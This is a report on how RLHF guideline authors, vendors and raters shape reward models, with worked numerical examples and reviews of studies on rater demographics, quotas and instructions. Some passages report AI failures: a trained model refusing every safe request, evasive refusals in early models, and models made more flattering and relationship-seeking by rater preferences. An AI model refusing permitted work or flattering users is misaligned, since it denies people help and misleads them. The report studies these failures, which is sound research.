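Vague instructions also leave raters to decide what they are judging. Coyne points out that raters told to ensure that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless could apply company policy, their own standards or those of the wider community. If raters interpret the task differently, the dataset combines answers to different questions. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

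Heavy workloads add to the effect. Lipsky's public employees had more cases than they could handle properly, so they developed shortcuts, some of them contrary to official policy. A hurried rater might favour whichever answer looks better researched, and Anthropic's early workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. One rater's odd habit has little effect on a large dataset because other raters have different habits, but if most raters share a habit, the reward model learns it as a preference, even though nobody chose it.

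Raters nevertheless have less freedom than the people Lipsky studied. His theory depends on workers having wide discretion and some independence from managers, which he says sets them apart from low-level workers in most organisations. A police officer often acts out of a manager's sight, and an arrest takes effect at once, whereas a rater's choices go into a database and have no effect until an engineer uses them.

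*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* defends Lipsky against commentators who argue that procedures, budgets and surveillance have ended discretion even in public services. Their argument is more convincing when applied to raters, some of whom work with monitoring software on their computers.

Public employees also keep their discretion partly because citizens want a person to consider their circumstances. Lipsky wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to machines. Raters, by contrast, never meet the people their choices affect, and developers already leave many of those choices to AI models.

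### A worked example

A model with invented numbers illustrates how much guideline authors and raters could each change the dataset. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between an answer in style A and one in style B. The guidelines specify which answer to prefer in 600 of them, and raters comply 90% of the time. Raters decide the other 400 by taste, with group P preferring style A 70% of the time and group Q preferring it 40% of the time.

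If group P makes 80% of the 400 comparisons and group Q makes 20%, style A wins 64% of them, or 256. If each group makes half, style A wins 55%, or 220, so changing the pool of raters changes 36 labels.

Suppose the guideline author keeps the original pool but reverses a clause that favoured style A and governs 200 of the 600 settled comparisons. Style A won 180 of those 200 under the old clause and wins 20 under the new one. The reversal changes 160 labels, more than four times as many as the change of pool did.

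But counting labels is misleading, because users see the model's answers, not the labels. Training converts each style's share of the labels into a reward, and when the penalty β is small, the difference between the styles becomes much larger in the answers than it was in the labels. The table shows the result for prompts that the guidelines don't cover, with β at 0.1 and an original model that wrote both styles equally often.

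| Comparisons made by group P | Labels won by style A | Factor by which training multiplies the odds of A | Trained model's answers in style A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 315 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 55% | 7.4 | 88% |
| 20% | 46% | 0.20 | 17% |

Changing the pool (top row to bottom row) alters 72 labels, fewer than half as many as reversing the clause. But it switches the model's usual style on all prompts of this kind, which account for 400 comparisons, while reversing the clause switches it on prompts that account for 200. If users' prompts come in the same proportions, changing the pool switches the model's usual style on twice as many of them.

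Replacing most of group P is a large change of staff, but a smaller change can also reverse the usual answer if the pool's labels are already split almost evenly between the styles. In this example, the styles tie when group P makes a third of the comparisons. Reducing its share from 40% to 25% changes only 18 labels, but the factor falls from 2.2 to 0.37 and style B becomes the usual answer.

Authors can also affect prompts for which they have written no rule, by choosing the raters. Suppose group P shares the researchers' tastes and makes up half the candidates. The 20-question test described earlier would produce a rater pool that is 77% group P. Style A would then win 63% of the labels instead of 55%, and the factor would rise from about 7 to about 200.

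One of two important assumptions here is that the reward model can distinguish the prompts the guidelines cover from those they don't. If it can't, it learns from all 1,000 comparisons together. If the guidelines also favour style A in all 600 of the comparisons they settle, style A wins about 80% of the total with the first pool in the table and 72% with the last, so taste no longer decides which style the reward model scores higher.

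The other assumption is that the original model produced both styles equally often. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the original model's imbalances carry over into the trained model, and that in extreme cases a minority preference can disappear. If the original model produced style A 1% of the time, a factor of 315 would raise that to 76%. With β at 1, the factor would be 1.8, and style A would stay below 2% even though most raters preferred it.

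Models tend to give less varied answers after reinforcement learning, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports. This is consistent with the table but doesn't show that small majorities of raters are the cause.

### Averaging raters who disagree

In the worked example, the reward model's input does not include which group made each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from that input. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students.

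Suppose mentioning the grant is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each, and is worth 20 to each of the others. The average benefit is 3.2 per user, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of the comparisons. Each comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to omit the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two answers, the majority's favourite wins, but with more, the result can also depend on how each answer does against ones that hardly anyone wants.

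Hidden context can also weaken guideline authors' control, because the reward model is trained without information about which instructions each rater followed. Raters judged helpfulness in one part of Anthropic's early data and harmlessness in another. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them with prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that was in neither set of instructions.

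*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the averaging differently. Under the paper's assumptions, a model trained on pooled comparisons affects people as if it picked a rater at random for each prompt and answered as that rater would. A rater's chance of being picked depends on how many of the comparisons they made, so whoever assigns the comparisons also sets those chances, perhaps without realising it.

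They applied this to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Some of those people would have been worse off with the trained model than with one that chose between answers at random. This result applies to a model that gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, as in the worked example with β at 1. With β at 0.1, a minority would see its preferred answer even less often.

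### Raters who misreport their preferences

Borda count can reward dishonesty. Suppose raters compare the warm and blunt answers to the user panicking about a presentation, along with an evasive answer that everyone likes least. Of these raters, 60% like the warm answer best and 40% the blunt one. If all of them answer honestly, the warm answer beats the blunt one 60% of the time and the evasive one every time, for an average of 80%. The blunt answer averages 70%.

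If the 40% who like bluntness pretend to prefer the evasive answer to the warm one, the warm answer's average drops to 60%, and the blunt answer, still at 70%, gets the highest reward. The result would change even if only slightly more than half of them did this.

Whether raters benefit from such a lie depends on how training uses the reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that raters who always choose consistently can't gain by lying if the model gives each answer as often as raters choose it. The raters in this example would then sometimes get the evasive answer, which they like least. But if training pushes the model almost entirely towards the highest-scoring answer, the evasive answer never appears and the lie does them no harm.

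Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied training methods intended for raters with diverse preferences. They proved that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to have a strong preference about a feature that none of the raters cares about.

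A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with k raters may deliver only 1/k of the best achievable benefit to them as a group. For 40 raters, about as many as InstructGPT had, that is 2.5%. Under stronger assumptions, they found a better compromise. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median, so one extreme report has little effect. To use it, a developer would have to record which rater made each comparison.

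These results assume that raters care how the finished model behaves. Raters also need to know how their labels will be combined, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that they become strategic once they know. Some raters, like Katya at Mercor, don't even know whose model they are training.

Pay and job security give raters a more immediate reason to misreport their opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes meant to elicit honest answers when nobody can check them, including some based on agreement between raters. Even so, a rater with unusual tastes may earn more by guessing the popular answer, or by trying to match the answer key if the vendor sets an accuracy target.

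### What an organised group would need

Aghion and Tirole suggest that one way to find out who has real authority is to see whom others try to influence. Suppose an organised group wants style B preferred in the 400 comparisons that the guidelines leave open, and group P currently makes 80% of those comparisons. The organised group could approach the guideline author, someone at the vendor or the raters.

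| Route | What the group needs | Style A's share afterwards (64% before) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline author | A new clause in favour of style B | 10% | Colleagues may have to approve the text |
| Vendor | Hiring that cuts group P's share of the work to 20% | 46% | Other vendors may supply raters too |
| Raters | Members who take over 22% of the comparisons and always choose style B | Just under 50% | Reviewers may notice the pattern |

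How many raters the group needs depends on how the work is divided. If 50,000 people all do the same amount, it takes 11,000 of them to do 22% of the comparisons. In Anthropic's early adversarial work, roughly 80% of the attacks came from about 50 people. If comparisons were that concentrated, 14 of the busiest raters could be enough.

Winning over a guideline author changes the most labels and may take only a few conversations, but it leaves a written rule that others can challenge. A change in whom a vendor hires is harder to see. A developer that receives only finished labels could mistake the new raters' taste for a change in public opinion.

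When users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI answered them. This suggests that people regard the developer as in charge, but it is weak evidence of who has real authority, because the public didn't know who the raters were and could hardly have lobbied them.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers can test these theories by changing one part of the process while keeping the others fixed. If raters' taste matters mainly where the guidelines don't settle the answer, replacing the raters should change few labels on prompts that the guidelines do settle and many more on the rest. If the labels don't change on either kind of prompt, the guideline authors may be determining them, or the old and new raters may have the same tastes.

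If guideline authors are in control, reversing a clause while keeping the same raters should reverse most of the labels it governs. Lipsky observed that teachers and police officers may resist policies they consider illegitimate, so raters should comply less with clauses they object to. The theory also implies that adding rules will eventually stop improving inter-rater agreement, once the rules start to conflict and raters have to choose between them.

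Another test is to have an AI model apply the guidelines in place of the raters. If the guidelines alone determine the labels, the model and the raters should agree. Disagreement may come from the raters' discretion, but it may also come from the model's own biases.

Testing the effect of β requires training language models on the raters' labels. If two pools of raters produce slightly different labels, the resulting models should behave more differently as β falls. The models should be most likely to favour opposite answers on prompts where the raters were almost evenly divided. Comparing only the labels would show just minor disagreements on those prompts.

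## Experiments that change who does the rating

Researchers can test whether it matters who the raters are by giving the same items to different people and comparing the results. OpenAI did this on a small scale for InstructGPT and found little difference, but its two sets of raters came from the same vendors. Other researchers have since recruited people who differ in politics, race, age, gender and country, and some have trained a separate model on each group's ratings.

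### Disagreement over harmful language

Much of this research concerns toxic posts, not chatbot answers. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies in which participants of varied backgrounds and political views rated posts containing anti-Black language, African American English (a dialect) or vulgarity. Conservative participants, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. A developer couldn't correct for this by treating conservatives as lenient raters, because they were stricter about the dialect.

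*DICES Dataset* (2023) extends the question to the safety of conversations with AI. It has many raters per conversation and shows how their votes divide by race, age and gender instead of reducing them to one verdict. If 30% of raters call a conversation unsafe, they could be 30% of every group or, in a pool split equally between women and men, 60% of the women and none of the men. A majority vote marks the conversation as safe in both cases. A dataset with one rater per item, as in most of InstructGPT's comparisons, can't distinguish the two cases either.

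Group differences are also easy to overstate. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a five-point scale, giving 13,036 ratings in total. Hispanic raters scored comments about 0.4 points lower than the study's reference group, and Black raters scored them about 0.2 points higher. Both differences were highly statistically significant. Women and men hardly differed.

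That analysis accounted for how offensive each comment was but not for how harsh each rater was in general. When Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) accounted for both in *Who and What?*, no single characteristic, including race, age and gender, still had an effect on its own. Their method also shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have removed some real differences.

The allowance matters because each rater gave about 50 ratings, and 50 ratings from one harsh rater are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about that rater's group. If consistent differences between raters account for a fifth of the variation in ratings, a standard correction makes the margins of error about 3.3 times as wide. Neither the difference for Hispanic raters nor the difference for Black raters would then be statistically significant.

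Groups still differed on particular kinds of comment. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. In a second dataset, on hate speech, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals tended to give higher ratings than younger liberals.

### Three measures of a difference

A reported difference between two groups of raters may refer to a detectable gap between their average ratings, the share of all the variation in ratings that group membership explains, or a change in a model trained on their ratings. One of these can be large while another is negligible.

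Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older raters each judge two pairs of answers to the user panicking about a presentation. One pair compares the warm answer with the blunt one, and the other compares the warm answer with a rude one. The preferences below are invented. As in the earlier worked model, the penalty β is 0.1 and the original model wrote both answers in each pair equally often.

| | Warm against blunt | Warm against rude |
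|---|---|---|
| Younger raters who prefer the warm answer | 60% | 90% |
| Older raters who prefer the warm answer | 50% | 80% |
| Gap statistically detectable | Yes | Yes |
| Share of variation that age explains | 1% | 2% |
| Warm answers after training on younger raters | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Warm answers after training on older raters | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The share of variation is the variance between the two groups' averages divided by the variance of all the individual choices. For the first pair, that is 0.0025 divided by 0.2475, or about 1%. The share is small because many people in each age group prefer the warm answer and many prefer the blunt one.

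In the first pair, age explains 1% of the variation, but replacing the raters moves the model from an even split between answers to almost always choosing the same one. Age explains twice as much in the second pair, but replacing the raters has no visible effect on the model because both groups favour the same answer by a wide margin.

In real datasets, raters' personal characteristics usually explain a small share of the variation in ratings. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) covers ten datasets of subjective judgements about text, in which these characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation, while differences between the texts explained up to 70%.

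Richer information about people can explain more of the variation in their responses. In *iNews* (2025), a study of emotional reactions to news, the content alone explained 13.1% of the variation in how strongly readers reacted. Adding many facts about each reader raised this to 28.6%. A model based on which individual gave each response reached 31.7%, so readers also differed in ways the researchers' questions had missed.

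The ecological fallacy, as it applies here, is assuming that a person will judge as their group does on average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested models that predict how individual raters will label toxic content. Giving the models each rater's demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports the opposite, that adding either demographics or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%. The results may be compatible, because Orlikowski and colleagues' models already learned something about each rater from that person's other labels, which left less for demographics to add. Demographics are most useful when a developer knows nothing else about the rater.

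### Preferences between chatbot answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied people's preferences between AI models' answers in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants chose what to talk about with the models, though the researchers asked that some conversations cover personal values or controversial matters. For each opening prompt, a participant saw answers from up to four of 21 models and rated them with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

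The PRISM researchers deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the ratings depend more on taste than those of paid raters who have to follow a developer's rules.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower among those in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher among those in Africa. These shifts may partly reflect what people asked about rather than their taste, because some models did much better on controversial subjects than on ordinary requests. Chance may also have played a part, since results from random samples of 100 participants varied enough to make the top ten models hard to separate.

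Kirk and colleagues found that individuals still preferred different answers within clusters of near-identical prompts. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

They also used samples of about 300 people each from the United States and Britain to simulate what would happen if a few participants chose one model for everyone. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider sample liked less. When all the participants making the choice came from one demographic group, people outside that group tended to be worse off.

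In the American sample, 100 white choosers did better for the sample as a whole than 100 representative choosers did, but worse for people who weren't white, which complicates the argument for representative groups. No choice could satisfy most people, either. When American participants saw the most popular model's answer beside three others picked at random, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

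Raters can express a preference only if the answers they see differ in the relevant way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, religious and secular raters alike must choose among those four, and their disagreement doesn't appear in the dataset.

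The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and, for each one, chose between a Llama model's default answer and three answers the researchers had selected. Two of the three reflected opposite values and the third was balanced. Most prompts contrasted either religious tradition with secular reasoning, or economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

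People within each country varied widely, but nearly all the English answers from the 21 models that the researchers then tested leaned towards secular reasoning and autonomy. That range matched only 41% of participants' preference scores. Only 15% of sets of four answers from one model included a traditional one. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably make their answers more varied.

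When the researchers asked a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", the proportion of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Under four methods of steering or training, models had learned traditional or security-minded preferences poorly, even from PRISM's varied answers. All four methods worked better with the new sets. Zhang and colleagues used this prompting method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

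The study concentrates on two broad contrasts in values, and another AI model, GPT-4o, classified the models' answers. Despite these limits, it is a reason to be cautious about any experiment in which new raters produce the same model as the old ones. The old and new raters may agree, or the answers may have been too similar for them to disagree about. In the second case, the engineer who generated the answers had already limited the raters' influence.

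### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared rater groups by the models their ratings produced. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, including 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from an AI model without safety filters, which was sometimes told to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

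Participants read short definitions in English or German before they began. Toxicity, for example, meant rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on particular groups. Participants then rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time.

Average ratings differed between some groups. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving a toxicity rating above some point on the scale, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance. By the same conversion, if liberals had a 50% chance of giving a high rating for emotional awareness, conservatives would have a 56% chance. If white participants had a 50% chance, Black participants would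 have a 59% chance.

Country had no significant effect on any of the five ratings, so the researchers didn't train separate American and German models. This result doesn't show that nationality is irrelevant, since both countries are rich and Western and all the prompts concerned gender.

For the training experiments, the researchers took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. They used DPO to train seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers.

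Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the share of answers that GPT-4o mini judged emotionally aware by 4.9 percentage points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised that share by 4.6 points. All three differences were statistically significant. Each set of ratings changed only the quality that the participants had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness.

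Other decisions about the same data had larger effects on toxicity.

| Change | Effect on toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings instead of the majority's verdict | 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.139 lower |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 lower |

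These comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because a majority vote turns about three ratings into one and a unanimity rule discards most of the answers, which also left the models with less data to learn from. Still, changing how disagreement was handled altered the models more than replacing male raters with female raters would have.

Unexpectedly, models trained on ratings from Black and conservative participants scored lower on emotional awareness, even though these participants had rated the original answers higher on it. Perhaps generous raters distinguish less sharply between good and mediocre answers, so their ratings provide less information for training. Or GPT-4o mini's scores may reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to that of white and liberal participants. Human experts agreed with those scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether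 Black or conservative participants would have found the models trained on their ratings less emotionally aware.

The consistent results across the seven models are also weaker evidence than they look, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The study's 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings of emotional awareness at most. Because participants rated random selections of answers, some of the difference between groups may come from which answers they happened to see. Training models on two random halves of one group would show how large a difference this can produce.

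The model that best predicts a group's ratings is not necessarily the one trained on that group's ratings. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 crowdworkers whether a moderator should treat two comments alike when they differed mainly in the group they mentioned, such as women or men. Each person judged 20 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. The researchers combined these judgements with older ones and trained small text classifiers on different groups' labels.

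The classifier trained on white raters' labels predicted non-white raters' labels with 58.4% accuracy, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The classifier trained on non-white raters' own labels scored 55.6%. A smaller dataset or more disagreement among non-white raters might explain the lower score. The labels recorded what raters thought the average American would say, not their own opinions.

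Lerner and colleagues then gave each demographic group's classifier one vote, instead of giving every label equal weight. They tested 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and this method predicted significantly better for nine and significantly worse for none.

Some of PRISM's participants later judged models trained on their own ratings. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after the original study. Each person talked with four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the standard version, and another had a description of the participant in its instructions. The researchers had trained a third on everyone's PRISM ratings and a fourth to adapt to each individual's ratings.

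Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but adapting to individuals brought only a small gain over training on everyone. The gain could be small even if individuals differ a lot, because PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, many of them comparing similar answers, which is little data for learning one person's taste. The experiment also had no model trained on a narrow group, so the improvement over the standard Llama could come from more human feedback of any kind rather than from the diversity of the people who gave it.

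### What quotas change

Some developers might respond to group differences with quotas, which set how many raters come from each group. Quotas correct a pool that is skewed in a consistent direction. In the example of the warm and blunt answers, if all the raters are younger, the model writes the warm answer 98% of the time, no matter how many raters the developer hires. If half the raters are older, the warm answer wins 55% of the comparisons, and the model writes it 88% of the time.

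Quotas do far less to reduce the effect of luck in which individuals are chosen. Suppose a developer picks 40 raters at random, about as many as InstructGPT had, from a population in which 55% prefer the warm answer. About one time in five, most of the 40 will prefer the blunt answer. Requiring 20 younger and 20 older raters removes only 1% of this chance variation, the share that age explains. Hiring 1,000 raters would almost eliminate the risk.

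People within real groups disagree substantially. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Two women could easily disagree about an answer more than the average woman and the average man did.

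Maurer and colleagues tested whether demographically similar groups of raters behave alike. They randomly split a dataset's 4,309 raters of toxic comments into two groups with similar characteristics that had rated the same comments under the same guidelines. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups. A developer that replaced its raters with others of the same age, gender and nationality could therefore expect some of the same rating patterns and some new ones.

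Quotas usually cover one characteristic at a time, so a pool can have the right share of women, non-white people and Republicans but few non-white Republican women. Lerner and colleagues' data included only five non-white Republican women over 38, compared with 377 non-white Democratic men in that age group.

Maurer and colleagues suggest matching some raters to the items instead. Comments with slurs against women, for example, could go to many women of different backgrounds, while comments that nobody disputes need fewer raters. They also found that raters' attitudes to a particular comment, such as whether it should be removed, predicted ratings more consistently than demographics did. These attitudes are less useful for recruitment, since a developer learns them only after showing people the comment.

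### The case for representative pools

The argument for representative pools is partly about fairness, because raters influence models that many other people use, and a narrow pool gives those people no say. Kirk and colleagues regard participation as a matter of justice, but acknowledge that people who give feedback rarely share in the profits.

Some evidence also suggests that representation changes the trained model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145 people from PRISM's raters. The panel closely matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained some Llama models only on this panel's feedback and others on feedback from all the raters, either unweighted or weighted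 by each person's chance of selection.

The weighting approximates training on many possible panels. If each panel has k members, the average training loss across all possible panels is:

average panel loss = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that the lottery selects rater i, Lᵢ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons (a measure of how poorly the model fits them), and Σ is the sum over all raters. A rater with a 50% chance of selection counts five times as much as one with a 10% chance, because people like the first rater are scarcer in the pool than in the population.

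Sana and colleagues judged the models against 75 principles that came from a separate representative panel of Americans. The models trained on the representative panel of 145 ranked first under all six ways of combining the results, ahead of those trained on a pool roughly ten times as large. The weighted models beat the unweighted ones, and the advantages grew with model size.

The comparison favours the panel in one respect, because the researchers matched it to the American population and then used American principles as the standard, although some of its members lived in other countries. The panel method also gave each member equal weight, no matter how many comparisons they had made, whereas ordinary training counts every comparison equally. Some of the gain may therefore come from limiting the influence of the busiest raters.

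Critics can object that a representative pool of raters can still lack expertise. A pool that perfectly matched the public would contain very few cardiologists, so it would struggle with medical answers, as GlobalLogic's raters did when they could no longer skip them. This objection is strong for questions with a right answer and for risks that appear only when a model gives the same answer to millions of people. It is much weaker for tone, because a cardiologist's preference for bluntness carries no more authority than anyone else's preference.

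Ali and colleagues reply that experts are a narrow group too, and that their knowledge should support public participation, not replace it. In their experiment, keeping every participant's ratings reduced toxicity more than following the majority did, so they argue that inclusion can make models safer. But the experiment didn't compare the public with experts, and a model that avoids rude language can still give dangerous medical advice.

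Representative raters may also reward behaviour that harms them. In *PRISM-X*, training on participants' preferences made the models more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People liked these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that they could be harmful in the long term. If most groups enjoy flattery, a quota wouldn't prevent this, and the raters would agree so closely that the data wouldn't reveal the problem.

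Finally, a representative pool gives a small minority only a small share of the comparisons, even on prompts involving insults aimed at that minority. A developer could give raters from that minority more weight on those prompts, as Maurer and colleagues' proposal would. But the developer would then have to decide which groups have the strongest claim to define each kind of harm, which it can't determine from demographic statistics.

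## Experiments that change the instructions or replace the raters with a model

Guideline authors are harder to study than raters because developers seldom let outsiders rewrite their instructions. Researchers can still give similar people different instructions and compare the labels, or have an AI model apply the instructions in place of raters.

### The same posts under three sets of instructions

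In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people in Britain to label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers chose posts on which earlier raters had split two to one, and randomly divided the participants into three groups of ten women and ten men.

One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech, setting aside their own feelings. A control group also judged posts against criteria, but received only a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

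| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Use your own judgement | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If the raters in each group had split in the same proportions on every post, 73.9% agreement would mean about 17 raters against 3, and 93.7% would mean less than one dissenter per post. Kappa is low in the other two groups because about four fifths of their labels fell in one category, so raters labelling at random in those proportions would agree about two thirds of the time.

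The control group was told to apply criteria and given a one-sentence definition, but its members agreed with each other no more than people who were asked for their opinions. Disagreements within both groups tended to be about the same posts. A developer that tells raters to prefer "harmless" answers and adds a line of explanation will probably, even if it thinks it has set a rule, collect the raters' own views.

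The experiment measured whether raters agreed with one another, not whether they gave the labels the guideline author wanted. It also asked yes-or-no questions about hate speech, and detailed rules are easier to write for those than for choosing between two decent answers to someone who is panicking. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide in advance whether to survey people's beliefs or apply one belief consistently, because a dataset collected without that decision serves neither purpose well.

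### What raters take from examples and omissions

Guidelines can also influence raters in unintended ways. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets that crowdworkers had written to test how well models understand language. They looked for the most common pattern of words among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, 72.7% of the examples shared that pattern, and so did 60.5% of what the crowdworkers wrote.

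One dataset tests whether models know how long events last. All three examples in its instructions asked "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions crowdworkers wrote, although there are many other ways to ask about duration. In five of the datasets, the pattern found in the instructions' examples was more common in the workers' writing than in the examples themselves.

Examples and data might share a pattern simply because the task calls for it. To test this, the researchers compared data collected with and without examples for two of the datasets, and found that the pattern was much rarer without examples.

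Raters who write demonstrations for a chatbot could pick up habits in the same way. If every example in the instructions of a good answer to a distressed user begins by calling the feeling normal, many demonstrations will probably begin that way too, and the model will learn to imitate them. Parmar and colleagues studied people who wrote text, so the effect on raters who only choose between answers may be smaller.

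An omission in the instructions can do more damage than a bad example. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI asked experienced raters to collect four answers to each prompt and grade them from 1 to 7. The researchers asked for varied answers but did not specify how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a needless refusal, which would get a low grade. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

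The trained model refused every safe request in the researchers' test, even though safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used for its reward model. This could have happened even if the raters graded every answer correctly under the guidelines. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal, taken from a list of about 50, to the set of answers for each safe prompt and training again.

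In another of their experiments, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The instructions did not cover this point, so the raters relied on what they knew.

Anthropic changed its instructions to raters in 2022. Workers testing its models had previously chosen the more harmless of two answers, and they often picked evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness scores between models trained only to be helpful and models trained to be both helpful and harmless then became much smaller.

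Bai and colleagues credit the new instruction, and the change is in the direction you would expect from it. But the company had also replaced its testers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork with people from the vendor Surge AI, so the instructions and the raters changed together.

### When principles conflict or fail to decide

Even detailed guidelines leave some cases open, and Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, devised a way to count them. They take a list of principles and, for each pair of answers, record which answer each principle favours, if either. Every pair then falls into one of three categories:

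- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Suppose the list for the panicking speaker contains "be kind", "be brief" and "be accurate". Kindness favours the warm answer, brevity favours the blunt one and accuracy favours neither, so the principles conflict and the rater has to choose. If the guideline author deletes "be brief", the conflict becomes a consensus for the warm answer. If the author also deletes "be kind", the only remaining principle is indifferent between the answers, and the rater must choose again.

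Buyl and colleagues then measure how judges, whether raters or models, use their discretion. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which a judge picks the answer that the principles oppose. When principles conflict, they count how often a judge follows each principle over another and use the Bradley-Terry formula to give each one a priority, much as a reward model gives each answer a reward. Discrepancy is the share of all pairs of principles that two judges rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones.

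The researchers applied these measures to Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and to a safety dataset from Peking University. They used a list of 21 principles, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of answer pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference.

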